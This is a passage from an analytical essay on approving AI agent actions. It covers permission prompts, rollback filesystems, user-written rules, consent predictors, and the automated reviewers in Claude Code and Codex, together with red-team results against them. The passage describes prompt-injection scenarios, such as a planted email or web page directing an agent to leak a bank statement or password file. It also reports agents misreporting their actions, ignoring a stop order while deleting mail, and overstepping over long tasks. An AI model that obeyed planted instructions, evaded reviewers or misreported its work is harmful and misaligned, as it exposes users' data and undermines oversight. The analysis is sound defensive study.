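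Agents' descriptions can also be wrong when no attacker is involved. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) watched eight people use commercial agents for *When Should Users Check?* and found that the most common error was a mismatch between the action the agent listed and the one it took. In one case, the agent listed a click on 4 July, but the screenshot showed 9 July selected. In one of the file-damage reports, an agent output "No problems occurred" immediately after erasing a file.

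For the bank statement, a poor request would be "The assistant wants to use send_email to complete your task. Allow?" This names a tool and repeats the agent's claim that the task requires it. Code could assemble a better request from records it already has.

| Text of the better request | Where the code gets it |
|---|---|
| Email your October bank statement to someone you have never written to? | The tool call, the attachment and the sent-mail folder |
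| You asked: "Read this week's email and add my flight to the calendar." | The user's request, copied word for word |
| The recipient's full email address | The tool call |
| This address appears in a message you received on Tuesday from an unknown sender. | A text search of the messages the assistant has read |
| You can't take this email back after it is sent. | A fixed property of the sending tool |

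The buttons could read "Don't send" and "Send statement", so even someone who skipped the rest would see what they were agreeing to. The request gives no reason for the action because only the model could supply one. Placing the user's own words beside the action lets the user see that the two don't match, without any explanation.

Finding the address in the stranger's email doesn't prove that the email caused the request, and an attacker might get around a simple text search. Labels that record where data came from could provide stronger evidence. Code can also miss violations. In tests, Hossain and colleagues' monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations, so about one in nine would have produced no warning. Their design therefore marks missing evidence as unknown instead of safe.

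An attacker may control some of the details shown in a request, such as a file name or a sender's display name. A full address is harder to fake than a display name, though many people won't recognise a misleading one. Once the user approves, the system must carry out exactly the action it displayed and ask again if any argument changes.

### Undoing an action instead of approving it

The calendar entry needs no such prompt, because the user can delete it. Salerno and colleagues concluded that users want to know whether an action can be undone and whether they can work out afterwards what happened.

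Agents' mistakes with files are often permanent. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined public reports of these mistakes. Among the cases where it could determine whether the harm was recoverable, 40% were unrecoverable, 29% took substantial effort to repair and 31% were easy to fix. People are probably more likely to report a lost drive than a mistake they reversed in a minute. The paper proposes YoloFS, a filesystem that changes when users have to decide.

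Suppose an agent runs a routine command that also deletes some documents. YoloFS stages the changes, keeping them separate from the real files. The agent sees the documents as deleted, but the originals remain in place until the user commits the session's changes, which the agent can't do itself. YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and gives the agent a list of the files the command created, altered or deleted. If the agent notices a mistake, it can return to an earlier snapshot and try something else.

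Once an agent has read a password, staging can't undo that, so YoloFS asks the user before a program opens a protected file. If a malicious component in a software project tries to read the user's login key during a build, the user sees a request to read that key, whereas an ordinary prompt would have shown only the build command.

The researchers gave Claude Code 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage. With YoloFS, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three it mistook the damage for normal behaviour, such as when a deployment script copied the source folder and then deleted the original. The real files were still safe, but a user would have had to spot the deletion in the final review. The experiment didn't test whether people would spot it, because software played the user throughout. A tired user could approve a long list of changes as reflexively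 as any other prompt.

On 112 routine tasks, Claude Code interrupted the user an average of 0.4 times per task with YoloFS and 0.9 times without it, and it completed almost all the tasks either way. Codex also averaged 0.4 with its own controls, so YoloFS's staging isn't the only way to reduce interruptions.

Staging suits files and would suit calendar entries too, but it suits email less well. A mail service could hold a message for a few minutes before sending it, but that helps only if the user notices the problem in time. A calendar entry with guests isn't easy to undo either, because the user can't recall the invitations.

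Users also need a way to withdraw permissions. Michael and Roesner found that most of the commercial agents they examined offered this prominently, while few research systems let people edit or revoke permissions they had already given.

### When to interrupt

Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users scrutinise plans more, which may well be true, but there would be a gap anyway because a plan contains many steps, any of which might be wrong. If users objected to 3% of steps, independently of one another, they would reject about 39% of 16-step plans with no extra scrutiny.

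A user who rejects a plan is often asking the agent to do the task another way, and little is lost because the work hasn't begun. But refusing a command halfway through can stall a task the user wants finished.

A plan that an agent makes before opening any email can't include an instruction from a stranger's message. When the user approves the plan, the system has a record of what they expected, so a later request to forward a bank statement is easier to recognize as unexpected. The approval doesn't cover anything the agent adds afterwards.

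Zhou and colleagues studied where to place checks once the work is under way. A user who looks only at the end may have to search the whole history for an error and then wait while the agent redoes everything after it. Checking every step avoids this but takes a lot of time. Their model picks the checks that minimise the user's expected total time. If the user has verified everything up to step i and the next check comes at step j, the expected remaining time is

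T(i, j) = C + P × V(j) + the sum, for each step m from i + 1 to j, of F(m) × [D(m) + R(m) + V(m − 1)].

C is the time the check takes, and P is the chance that every step since the last check is right. F(m) is the chance that the first mistake is at step m, D(m) is the time to find and correct it, and R(m) is the time to redo the steps from m to j. V is the lowest expected time to finish the task from a given step. The software works backwards from the last step and chooses the j with the lowest total each time.

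In the study's image-editing task, each of 12 steps had a 91% chance of being right. The chance that all 12 were right was only 32%, so someone who checked only at the end would usually find a mistake. Someone who checked after four steps would have a 69% chance of finding no mistakes, and would have only four steps to search if something was wrong.

Forty-eight people then supervised a simulated agent in shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Compared with one check at the end, checks placed by the model reduced the average time per task by 13.5%, from 265 to 229 seconds. They cut the time by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. Thirty-nine participants preferred the intermediate checks. Participants may have been more tolerant of interruptions than usual, since six of the seven tasks each person did contained a mistake.

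The model measures only time. It can't be used to decide when to protect the user from the stranger's email, because redoing the work won't recover the bank statement, and an attacker's instruction doesn't arrive with a known probability at each step. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future systems add mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is. For an email to a new recipient, that check belongs immediately before sending, when the code has the final recipient and attachment.

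Sometimes one question can replace many. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) give the example of an email listing ten tasks, each of which would normally need approval because the list came from outside. Their agent, Prudentia, can ask the user to endorse the email as trustworthy and then carry out all ten. The researchers counted how many approvals the agent would need and assumed that users would give them, so their tests don't show whether users would endorse the right emails. A user who endorses an email vouches for all of its text, including anything an attacker has hidden in white letters at the bottom, so the request would have to display all of that text in a way that keeps the sender from hiding any of it.

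## Can users, or software that learns from them, decide in advance?

Endorsing an email once lets an agent act on all ten tasks in it and saves the user nine approvals, but only for that email. With a standing rule, the user decides in advance whether to allow a kind of action, refuse it or be asked each time, and the software applies that decision to every later action of that kind.

People tend to answer their fiftieth approval prompt of the day badly, while code applies a rule the same way every time. A user can also write a rule at a quiet moment, before a stranger's email can make a request look reasonable. A rule against emailing anyone the user has never written to would stop the assistant in the flight example from forwarding the bank statement, even if the user noticed nothing. But the user has to foresee roughly what will come up and accept that the rule will sometimes be wrong.

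### Rules written before the day begins

Ting Yan tested this idea in an August 2026 experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* Yan publicly registered the outcomes and analysis before collecting the main data. In the experiment, 113 people who worked outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions as it sorted the inbox and calendar, got the user to the airport and finished the trip plans. Eleven actions were part of the assigned tasks. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, posting publicly that the user was travelling or reading private messages.

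One group allowed or denied every action. For a second group, a model had already reviewed the actions, letting eight run and leaving ten for the participant to decide. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. Five routine actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

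| | Approve every action | Model reviews first | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The model had passed all seven overreach actions to the second group, so the 53.9% reflects the participants' own decisions. The people who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than those asked to approve each action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than those with model review (3.2 to 25.8).

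Participants put off most decisions by choosing "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They chose "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10, and 16 of the 35 people chose "ask" for all four categories. The table covers the group's 245 overreach actions, seven for each person.

| Rule covering the action | Overreach actions | Went ahead | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | 199 | 133 | 66 |
| Allow | 15 | 15 | 0 |
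| Never | 31 | 0 | 31 |
| Total | 245 | 148 | 97 |

The damage came mainly from the prompts that the "ask" rules produced. Participants approved 67% of the overreach actions they saw, compared with 40% in the group asked to approve every action and 46% in the group with model review. Their approval rate was the highest of the three groups for each of the seven actions. For reading private messages, it was 74%, compared with 35% and 43%.

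These rates aren't quite comparable, because people who had chosen "never" for a category saw no prompts for it. The count therefore left out the people most likely to refuse. But that can't explain the whole gap. Even if participants had refused every action that a "never" or "allow" rule settled, they would still have approved 133 of 245, or 54%.

It is unclear why writing rules would make people more lenient. Perhaps setting a rule made them feel they had already dealt with the risk, though the experiment can't show this. Participants in all three groups reported high control, so feeling in control was not a reliable sign of whether they had become more lenient.

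Some of the approvals may have been sensible. All 31 people asked about a call to the airport to confirm the flight approved it, and a user may be glad of a step they didn't think to request. Others are harder to defend. Before the task, participants had said how they would want the assistant to handle various examples. In 56 cases, a participant who had answered "never" to an example later saw a prompt for the matching overreach action, and in 24 of those cases they approved it. They may have reconsidered on seeing the details, but nothing real was at stake, and no attacker had tried to make the requests persuasive.

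The experiment compared three complete designs that differed in several ways, so it can't isolate the effect of writing rules. Assignment was only partly random, because Yan later recruited extra people for the rules group alone. Among the 94 participants recruited before that, the gaps were, if anything, larger, at 25 points and 19 points, although only 16 of them had written rules. After correcting for multiple comparisons, the difference from approving every action remained statistically reliable, but the difference from model review did not.

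The result is evidence against these four rules, but weaker evidence against rules that decide an action outright. Both private-data actions in the simulated day were overreach, so "never" would have blocked them without stopping any assigned task, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it. If all 35 had, the rules group would have blocked 36 more actions and reached 54%, about level with model review. However, the participants couldn't know what would happen in the simulated day, and outside an experiment an assistant often needs private data.

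For money, none of the three answers was good. "Never" would have blocked the $35 airport ride that the user had requested, while "allow" would also have permitted the lounge pass. Salerno and colleagues similarly found that programmers' decisions depended on the task, the risk and the environment as well as the kind of action. A rule that specified an amount or a recipient would be easier to commit to, but it would take longer to write. Yan's participants spent about 31 seconds, by subtraction, on all four rules, which left little time for the careful deliberation that makes standing rules attractive.

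### Rules written after too many prompts

Programmers already write nominally narrower rules. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands to run without a prompt. A typical rule specifies how a command must start and allows any ending.

Such a rule can allow far more than it seems to. Someone tired of approving test runs might allow every command that begins with "python". But Python is an interpreter, a program that carries out whatever instructions it receives, including instructions to delete a folder or upload a password file. Anthropic regards rules like this as essentially equivalent to allowing everything. It reports that 5% allow any shell command outright and another 43% have rules that allow an interpreter. The wording leaves unclear whether these are shares of all users, in which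 case nearly everyone who wrote a rule gave the agent access to the whole machine, or only of users with rules, in which case about half did.

Yan's participants mostly wrote rules that were too cautious to decide anything, while many of these programmers wrote rules that were far too broad. Timing may explain part of the difference, because Yan's participants wrote their rules before seeing any requests, whereas a programmer usually writes a rule to stop a recurring request. Neither group could easily express what it probably wanted, such as "run this project's tests" or "pay for the ride I asked for".

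Anthropic's remedy is to suspend the broadest rules while Claude Code runs with its automated reviewer. Claude Code then ignores any allow rule that would permit arbitrary code, because commands covered by the rule would otherwise skip the reviewer. The rule applies again as soon as the user switches to another mode.

### Turning one answer into a rule

A user could instead answer one real request and let the software work out a rule from the answer. The user then doesn't have to write a rule from scratch or deal with awkward syntax, but one answer fits many rules. Suppose the user lets the assistant send this week's flight itinerary to their partner. The user might also be happy for it to send the partner any itinerary or any document, or to send itineraries to other people.

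In *Janus*, Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) built a system for comparing ways of involving users in such decisions. They tested six permission assistants in three scenarios. One of the six turns a single decision into a broader rule, but as Yan summarises the results, a rule that suited one case did not always fit a later one. Input from users could greatly strengthen security, and help from AI could reduce the effort of deciding, but no design was best in every scenario. Brigham and colleagues also conclude that designers must allow for permission fatigue. All the answers came from three kinds of simulated user, so the study is better evidence of the designs' weak points than of how people would use them.

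Another approach lets the user choose how broadly an approval applies. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes ConLeash, a program that sits between an agent and its tools. It reduces each tool call to four features: where the input comes from, where the output goes, how sensitive the data is and what effects the call has. When a call needs approval, the user picks one of several boundaries, some wider than others, defined by these features. ConLeash later allows a call without a prompt only if it stays inside an approved boundary on all four features.

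In the paper's example, an agent needs to search for pricing data while answering a customer, and the user allows searches anywhere in the sales project's folder. Further searches there run without a prompt. When the agent tries to search the user's whole home directory with the same tool, ConLeash prompts the user again because the search extends beyond the approved folder. It would also prompt the user if the agent tried to delete a file in the sales folder, because the user approved only reading. An ordinary "always allow" for the tool would have allowed all of these actions without another prompt.

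On a benchmark of 984 recorded sequences of tool calls, ConLeash let through 98.3% of the harmless calls and caught 99.4% of those that went beyond what the user had approved. In 50 real agent sessions, it caught 278 of 291 such calls. These figures measure how well the software keeps to a boundary, but there is little evidence on whether people choose sensible boundaries. Sixteen people tried ConLeash and a conventional system, and they gave standing permission 3.5 times as often when they could limit its extent. That suggests people will decide in advance, as Yan's participants mostly would not, if the choice is concrete enough. But more standing permissions also mean more actions that nobody checks, so it matters a great deal how broad those permissions are.

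Software can also widen permissions without giving the user a choice. Two of the 21 research systems that Michael and Roesner reviewed update their rules based on which actions the user allows or denies, but give the user no way to prevent or reverse the update. Such a system could apply one hurried decision to every similar request from then on.

### Rules in plain language

Typing "never email my bank statements to anyone" is easier than choosing a boundary, but giving the agent that sentence as an instruction doesn't enforce it, because it only adds to the text that influences the model's output. Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it then began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to.

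Several systems therefore use a model to translate the user's sentence into a formal rule, which other software applies. In AC4A, the system that divides a calendar into years, months and days, a user can ask to "grant access to calendar for July to see my schedule". A model converts this into a permission for the right part of the calendar, which the user can check and edit before it takes effect. Sharma and Grossman also let the system infer permissions from a task description in the same way.

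ConLeash does something similar for prohibitions. A user might write that the agent must never send files from outside the project folder to external recipients. ConLeash turns this into a rule in Datalog, a language for logical statements that a computer can check. The rule blocks matching calls even if the user has allowed them elsewhere, so a careless "always allow" for email wouldn't override it.

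The timing of the translation matters as much as its quality. As with other limits, fixing the rule before the agent reads any email is safest. Michael and Roesner refuse to call enforcement deterministic when a language model writes the enforcement code, partly because a prompt injection could reach that model. Some systems write new code for every request, which gives an attacker more opportunities than translating the rule once in advance.

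A mistranslated rule is also worse than a mistaken click, because it applies every time. Everyday sentences are often ambiguous. "Keep my photos private" might or might not forbid a backup, a shared family album or a screenshot attached to a complaint. Even a clear rule works only if the software recognises which tools it covers. In Yan's separate test of that step, a model missed 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked.

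Letting the user review the result helps only if they can read it. Most people could check "read, July 2026" but not a line of Datalog. For "ask" rules, Yan suggests showing the user some typical actions and what the rule would do with each, and that would work here too. A person who sees that their photo rule blocks the family album will know it isn't what they meant.

### Predicting the answer

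The remaining option is for users to write no rules and let software guess what they would say. Wu and colleagues built such a predictor from the choices of the 205 people in their study, who had imagined training a personal assistant. For each piece of data a tool requested, participants could choose to always share it, share it this time, refuse this time or never share it.

The predictor works in two stages. The first predicts answers much as a film service recommends titles. It represents people and requests as points in a network, links each person to the requests they have answered, and estimates a missing answer from people with similar histories. For example, if someone's earlier choices match those of people who withheld their social security number from a tax tool, that person would probably withhold it too. The predictor uses only the highest-confidence estimates from this stage,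 which cover 35% of requests.

The second stage is a language model. It receives the user's own earlier decisions, facts about the user such as age group and attitude to privacy, and the first stage's confident estimates, written out as further examples. It then predicts whether the user would allow the new request and gives a confidence score.

The combination of the language model and other people's choices matched users' actual choices 85.1% of the time. The language model alone reached 84.4%, so other people's choices added less than a percentage point overall, though they reduced how often it wrongly granted access. The user's own history mattered more. Without any earlier decisions, accuracy was 66.9%, and decisions from one to four tasks raised it by 10.8 percentage points. People had allowed 5,244 of the 7,563 requests in the test, so a program that allowed every request would have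 scored 69.3%. A predictor with no history of the user is less accurate than that, although it does refuse some requests.

Overall accuracy does not distinguish requests wrongly allowed from requests wrongly refused. The predictor allowed 15.2% of the requests that people had refused, and refused 14.8% of those they had allowed. For a day with 100 requests in the same proportions, that gives roughly the following.

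| | User would allow | User would refuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor allows | 59 | 5 | 64 |
| Predictor refuses | 10 | 26 | 36 |
| Total | 69 | 31 | 100 |

The ten wrong refusals are a nuisance, but the user can often see that a task has stalled and correct the decision. The five wrong grants are more serious because the data has already been shared and the user gets no sign of the mistake. Wrong grants would add up to about 140 over a 30-day month. Someone whose assistant made only 20 requests a day would still have about one wrong grant and two wrong refusals daily.

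Wu and colleagues suggest having the software answer only when it is confident and leaving the rest to the user. At the strictest setting they report, accuracy rises to 94.4%, but the predictor answers only 25.9% of requests. Of the 100 requests in the example, it would decide 26 and get one or two wrong. The user would still face 74 prompts, a modest reduction for someone who has already stopped reading them.

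Accuracy also varied between users. Predictions were perfect for 12.7% of users, but accuracy averaged only 69.7% for the worst-predicted fifth. The software did badly for people whose choices varied from one part of life to another. One participant freely shared data about travel and health but mostly refused to for finance, social life and shopping, and the software predicted that person's choices correctly 49% of the time. This kind of software may work worst for people who draw careful distinctions, who also have the most reason to want control.

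The test was also easier than real use because Wu and colleagues counted only answers of "always" and "never", the only ones participants meant the assistant to learn from. On average, people gave such answers to about 45% of requests. For the rest, they decided once and wanted to be asked again. The 85.1% therefore applies to requests on which people had settled views, and it is hard to know what a correct prediction would be when someone wants to be asked each time.

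A more cautious method looks for an earlier decision that already settles the new one. Flemings, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment*, give the example of a user who approved sharing their full social security number with a bank to open an account. If the same bank asks for part of the number for the same purpose, the earlier approval covers it. Their system, ARIEL, uses a model to rank kinds of data by sensitivity, then applies ordinary rules to compare the old request with the new one. If no earlier decision covers the new request, ARIEL asks the user.

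For requests that users would approve, ARIEL reduced the error in F1, a score that combines wrong grants with missed approvals, by up to 40.6% compared with a model given the earlier decisions as examples. It can also show which earlier decision it relied on, so the user can check it. The reasoning is strongest when the requested data is part of the data covered by the earlier decision, and weaker when it is only less sensitive, because a patient who tells a clinic about an illness hasn't agreed to give it their employer's name. Flemings and colleagues assume that nobody designs requests to manipulate the agent, so their results don't cover prompt injection.

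These error rates may not hold against an attacker. The five wrong grants in the table come from ordinary requests, but an attacker can look for the kind of request the predictor tends to allow and keep sending it.

### Is a predicted choice consent?

Under the EU definition, consent needs a statement or a clear affirmative action, and a software prediction of the user's choice is neither. The user has not acted on the request and may never learn of it. Users could agree in advance to let the software predict for them, but that agreement would be about as specific as a single click that grants access to a whole mailbox.

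The law of agency is more permissive, because an agent may act on a reasonable belief about what the principal wants. A secretary who has booked aisle seats for years doesn't need to ask again, and a similar argument can justify relying on predictions from the user's own steady habits. The argument is weaker for predictions based on other people's choices, however accurate, because those people have no authority to speak for the user.

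Even a user's own past decisions can mislead software that learns from them. In the study by Wu and colleagues, participants who mistakenly thought a task needed certain data agreed to share it about 78% of the time. A predictor trained on those answers would repeat the mistake and still be rated accurate because it matched them. The same is true of approvals that a tired user gave without reading, and when the predictor acts on them, it removes prompts that might have led the user to reconsider.

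These objections apply mainly to predictions that grant access. If the software refuses a request without asking, the user can undo the refusal by overruling it. If the predictor in the table could only refuse, it would decide 36 of the 100 requests, ten of them wrongly, and leave the other 64 to the user. No data would be released based on a prediction.

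## Should a second AI model approve actions in the user's place?

An automated reviewer compares each action an agent proposes with a written policy and with what the user has asked for, then allows or blocks it. This differs from a predictor, which estimates how a particular user would answer. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both have automated reviewers. Claude Code's runs in auto mode, which began in March 2026 as an optional preview. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* then recommended using it in isolated environments. Anthropic says that by late November, interactive terminal sessions on every plan started in auto mode.

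### How Claude Code's reviewer works

Most actions never reach the reviewer. Claude Code first applies the user's standing rules, so a "deny" rule still blocks an action and an "ask" rule prompts the user. It then allows read-only actions and edits to files in the project folder, except for a few protected files such as its own settings. Most of what remains goes to the reviewer, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools.

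Suppose a programmer asks the agent to find out why a test fails, and the agent opens a web page containing a planted instruction to send a password file to an outside address. Separate software scans the page before the agent reads it. If the text looks like an attempt to take over the agent, the software still passes the page on but adds a warning to distrust the text and return to the user's request.

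If the agent then tries to send the file, the reviewer decides whether to allow it based on the user's messages, the project's file of standing instructions, and the agent's tool calls other than simple lookups. It doesn't receive the web page, any other tool results, or the agent's explanations. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that leaving out tool results keeps an attacker's text away from the reviewer, and leaving out explanations prevents the agent from arguing that a dangerous action is fine. When Anthropic tried including both, the reviewer did worse on a test of real overreach. Without the user's messages, tool results, or explanations, the reviewer caught the most dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

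If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel a job with a particular number, the restriction prevents the reviewer from knowing whether the number came from a search or the agent made it up.

The review has two stages. The first gives only a yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, the second stage reviews the same material, reasoning step by step. In March, Anthropic measured what each stage contributed.

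| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic staff | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases of overreach | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the needless blocks but also allows some actions that the first correctly blocked. The 17% figure comes from so few cases that the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic has since changed the reviewer and the model it runs on, so the current rates may differ.

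Most blocks are soft, so the user can clear them by naming the action. For example, the agent may overwrite a shared project's history if the user asks it to do so on a named branch, but not if the user only says "clean up the repo". Hard blocks apply even when the user explicitly requests the action. The built-in one covers sending private data outside, and Anthropic lets users and organisations add others. To carry out a hard-blocked action, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

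When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer method. If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. The user then has to make some of the hardest decisions, but will probably read a rare prompt more carefully than the hundredth of the day. If the reviewer returns no usable verdict, Claude Code refuses the action.

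### How Codex's reviewer differs

Codex normally works in a sandbox that limits which files it can change and blocks internet access. Its reviewer, auto-review, considers only requests to go beyond those limits. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 without review. The other 720 would each have interrupted a person, but the reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. The agent found another way in four of the seven, leaving three interruptions.

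A model's 99% approval rate is as ambiguous as the 97% rate of Claude Code's users, since nearly all the requests may be harmless. OpenAI therefore also tested its reviewer on artificial dangerous cases. The reviewer refused 90.3% of those involving overreach and 99.3% of those involving prompt injection. The 99.3% figure covers only running outside code, stealing secrets and uploading data. It falls to 90.2% when deletion and tampering are included, though Trębacz and colleagues considered most of the additional misses too minor to block.

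The two reviewers also receive different evidence, as OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains.

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Tool results | Withheld | Relevant ones included |
| Agent's messages to the user | Withheld | Included |
| Agent's hidden reasoning | Withheld | Withheld |
| After repeated refusals | Asks the user, after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | Stops work on the request, after 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 |
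| Starting it | On by default | User must enable and select it |

Codex's reviewer can trace a job number to the search that produced it and run its own read-only checks, but it may also read the attacker's text. Anthropic's comparison favours withholding the results, at least for its own reviewer. However, nobody appears to have tested the two designs with the same underlying model.

### What outside testers found

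Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test both products against prompt injection, using the versions available on 17 July 2026. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios, withheld them from Anthropic and ran each one ten times per model. An attack counted as successful if it would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as leaked data or financial fraud. Trajectory Labs also tested each product with its approval checks switched off. Anthropic published the results as percentages, and the counts below are calculated from them.

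| Model | Checks switched off | With automated reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0.09% (2 of 2,160) | 0% (0 of 2,160) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% (137 of 720) | 5.83% (42 of 720) |

Claude's result is excellent, but the models account for almost all of it. Without auto mode, they resisted all but two attacks, so the reviewer had almost nothing left to stop, and chance could easily explain the difference between two and zero. Claude with no reviewer also did better than GPT-5.6 Sol with one, so the comparison between companies is mostly a comparison of models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own tests found the same weakness in GPT-5.6, which resisted direct attacks well but did worse when they arrived through tools.

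For GPT-5.6 Sol, successful attacks fell by 69% with auto-review. This is the better evidence that a reviewer can help, but it is imperfect too. Switching off the checks in Codex also removes the sandbox, which may have stopped some of the attacks by itself. OpenAI released a new version of auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results. In the tests, both products used browser tools built by Trajectory Labs, without the companies' own browser safeguards.

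Some attacks could still work despite a score of zero. Even if the 72 scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, and 4% of possible attacks worked, the test would have about a one-in-twenty chance of finding none that did. Real attackers also don't choose attacks at random. Trajectory Labs had refined its attacks against an older Claude model, whereas an attacker can keep adjusting one against the current model and its reviewer. About three weeks after Anthropic's announcement, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) reported that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on auto mode that, by his account, works 80% of the time.

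Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the reviewer more directly in a two-week pilot with Anthropic. It inserted harmful actions into records of real coding sessions and checked whether the reviewer would block them, so the agent's own resistance to attack did not affect the results. Apollo gave Anthropic some of the successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about its environment, such as whether a code repository is public.

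Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Some of that improvement could be because Anthropic had seen some of the attacks. On the attacks Apollo had withheld, the strengthened reviewer caught about half of those it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. If the miss rate on the withheld attacks also started at 12%, it fell to roughly 8%, so most of the improvement seems to apply to new attacks too. Anthropic cautions that the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, and that 7% isn't the miss rate in ordinary use.

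Apollo Research is developing its own monitoring product, according to its *Apollo x Tailscale* (2026), so it has a commercial interest in this kind of testing. In a notice on the same page, Apollo reports that it ran a similar pilot on Codex's auto-review in September and found vulnerabilities, which OpenAI is working to fix. The notice gives no miss rate.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded each session for harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than it looks because users chose their own mode, and the percentages would change if the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in one mode than in the other.

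All these figures are about coding. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on its main paid plans, and people use those apps for many other tasks. A reviewer that recognises a dangerous shell command may be worse at recognising an email that shouldn't go to a particular person.

### The case against a model as judge

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, argue that people must remain the final authority on what an agent may do. One of their objections is that using a second language model to approve actions is circular, because an attack that deceives the agent might deceive the reviewer too. They don't expect better models to solve this, because the weakness comes from using one language model to guard another.

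Restricting what the reviewer reads partly solves this problem. In the flight example, a reviewer like Claude Code's would receive the user's request to add a flight and the tool call that forwards a bank statement, but not the stranger's email. The stranger would have to persuade the agent to take an action that also looks like part of the user's request, which is considerably harder than persuading the agent alone.

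Wang and colleagues anticipate this reply. They accept that a tightly restricted judge can handle narrow, structured decisions, but doubt it can handle the open-ended ones that matter most. They cite research in which models trained as judges became much less accurate outside their training data. That evidence applies less directly to Claude Code, whose reviewer is a general-purpose model following a written policy. But the agent writes its tool calls after reading the attacker's text, so the attacker still has some influence over what the reviewer receives. If the project came from somebody else, an outsider may also have written its standing instructions.

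OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead auto-review, and Trębacz and colleagues don't expect this kind of system to offer firm guarantees. The circularity objection therefore rules out treating a reviewer as a boundary, but not using one to make harm less frequent.

Wang and colleagues also object that a reviewer lacks the user's private context. An email that is fine to send to the user's accountant could be disastrous if the address belongs to someone else, and even a more capable model can't deduce whose address it is without that information. Users can supply some of these facts in advance. Claude Code's settings, for example, let them list trusted services and say who may receive data from a sensitive location. An agent could also ask the user, but auto mode nudges Claude to continue without stopping for clarifying questions. That may be the wrong tradeoff, since agents that consulted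 the user overstepped less often in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, though asking wasn't necessarily the cause.

A user's private knowledge helps only if the user reads the prompt, and the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands that the automated reviewer blocked. This is a strong argument against sending every action to a person. It doesn't show that a reviewer can do without the user's private knowledge, because those commands were clearly dangerous and could be rejected without it. Nobody has run the same experiment with actions that only the user could judge.

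The third objection is that the reviewer measures each action against an imprecise request. Anthropic's own results support this. In most of the misses it examined in March, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorised by the user. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR", a proposed code change, and the reviewer treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) also lists what counts as user authorisation among the questions that developers of such reviewers have to work out.

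Auto mode interprets requests strictly. Anything the agent chose for itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and an approval has to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. A user can also forbid something in conversation, such as by writing "don't push", and the reviewer should then block it until the user lifts the ban. The ban can disappear when Claude Code shortens a long conversation to save space, so Anthropic recommends a "deny" rule for any ban that has to last.

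Wang and colleagues also appeal to industry practice. They examined 21 products as of April 2026 and found none that used a model to check actions against the user's intent. That finding is hard to reconcile with auto mode, which had launched in March and does roughly that, and it is now out of date. Wang and colleagues would, however, let models filter out the clearly safe and clearly dangerous actions and leave the rest to people, so they disagree with Anthropic and OpenAI mainly about the doubtful cases.

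Neither side's argument fully addresses a series of actions that are each acceptable but add up to something the user would have refused. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes this happening during internal use of a model built to work for long periods. OpenAI paused access to the model and added a monitor that follows the work throughout. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who can inspect what happened and decide whether to continue. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted behaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity.

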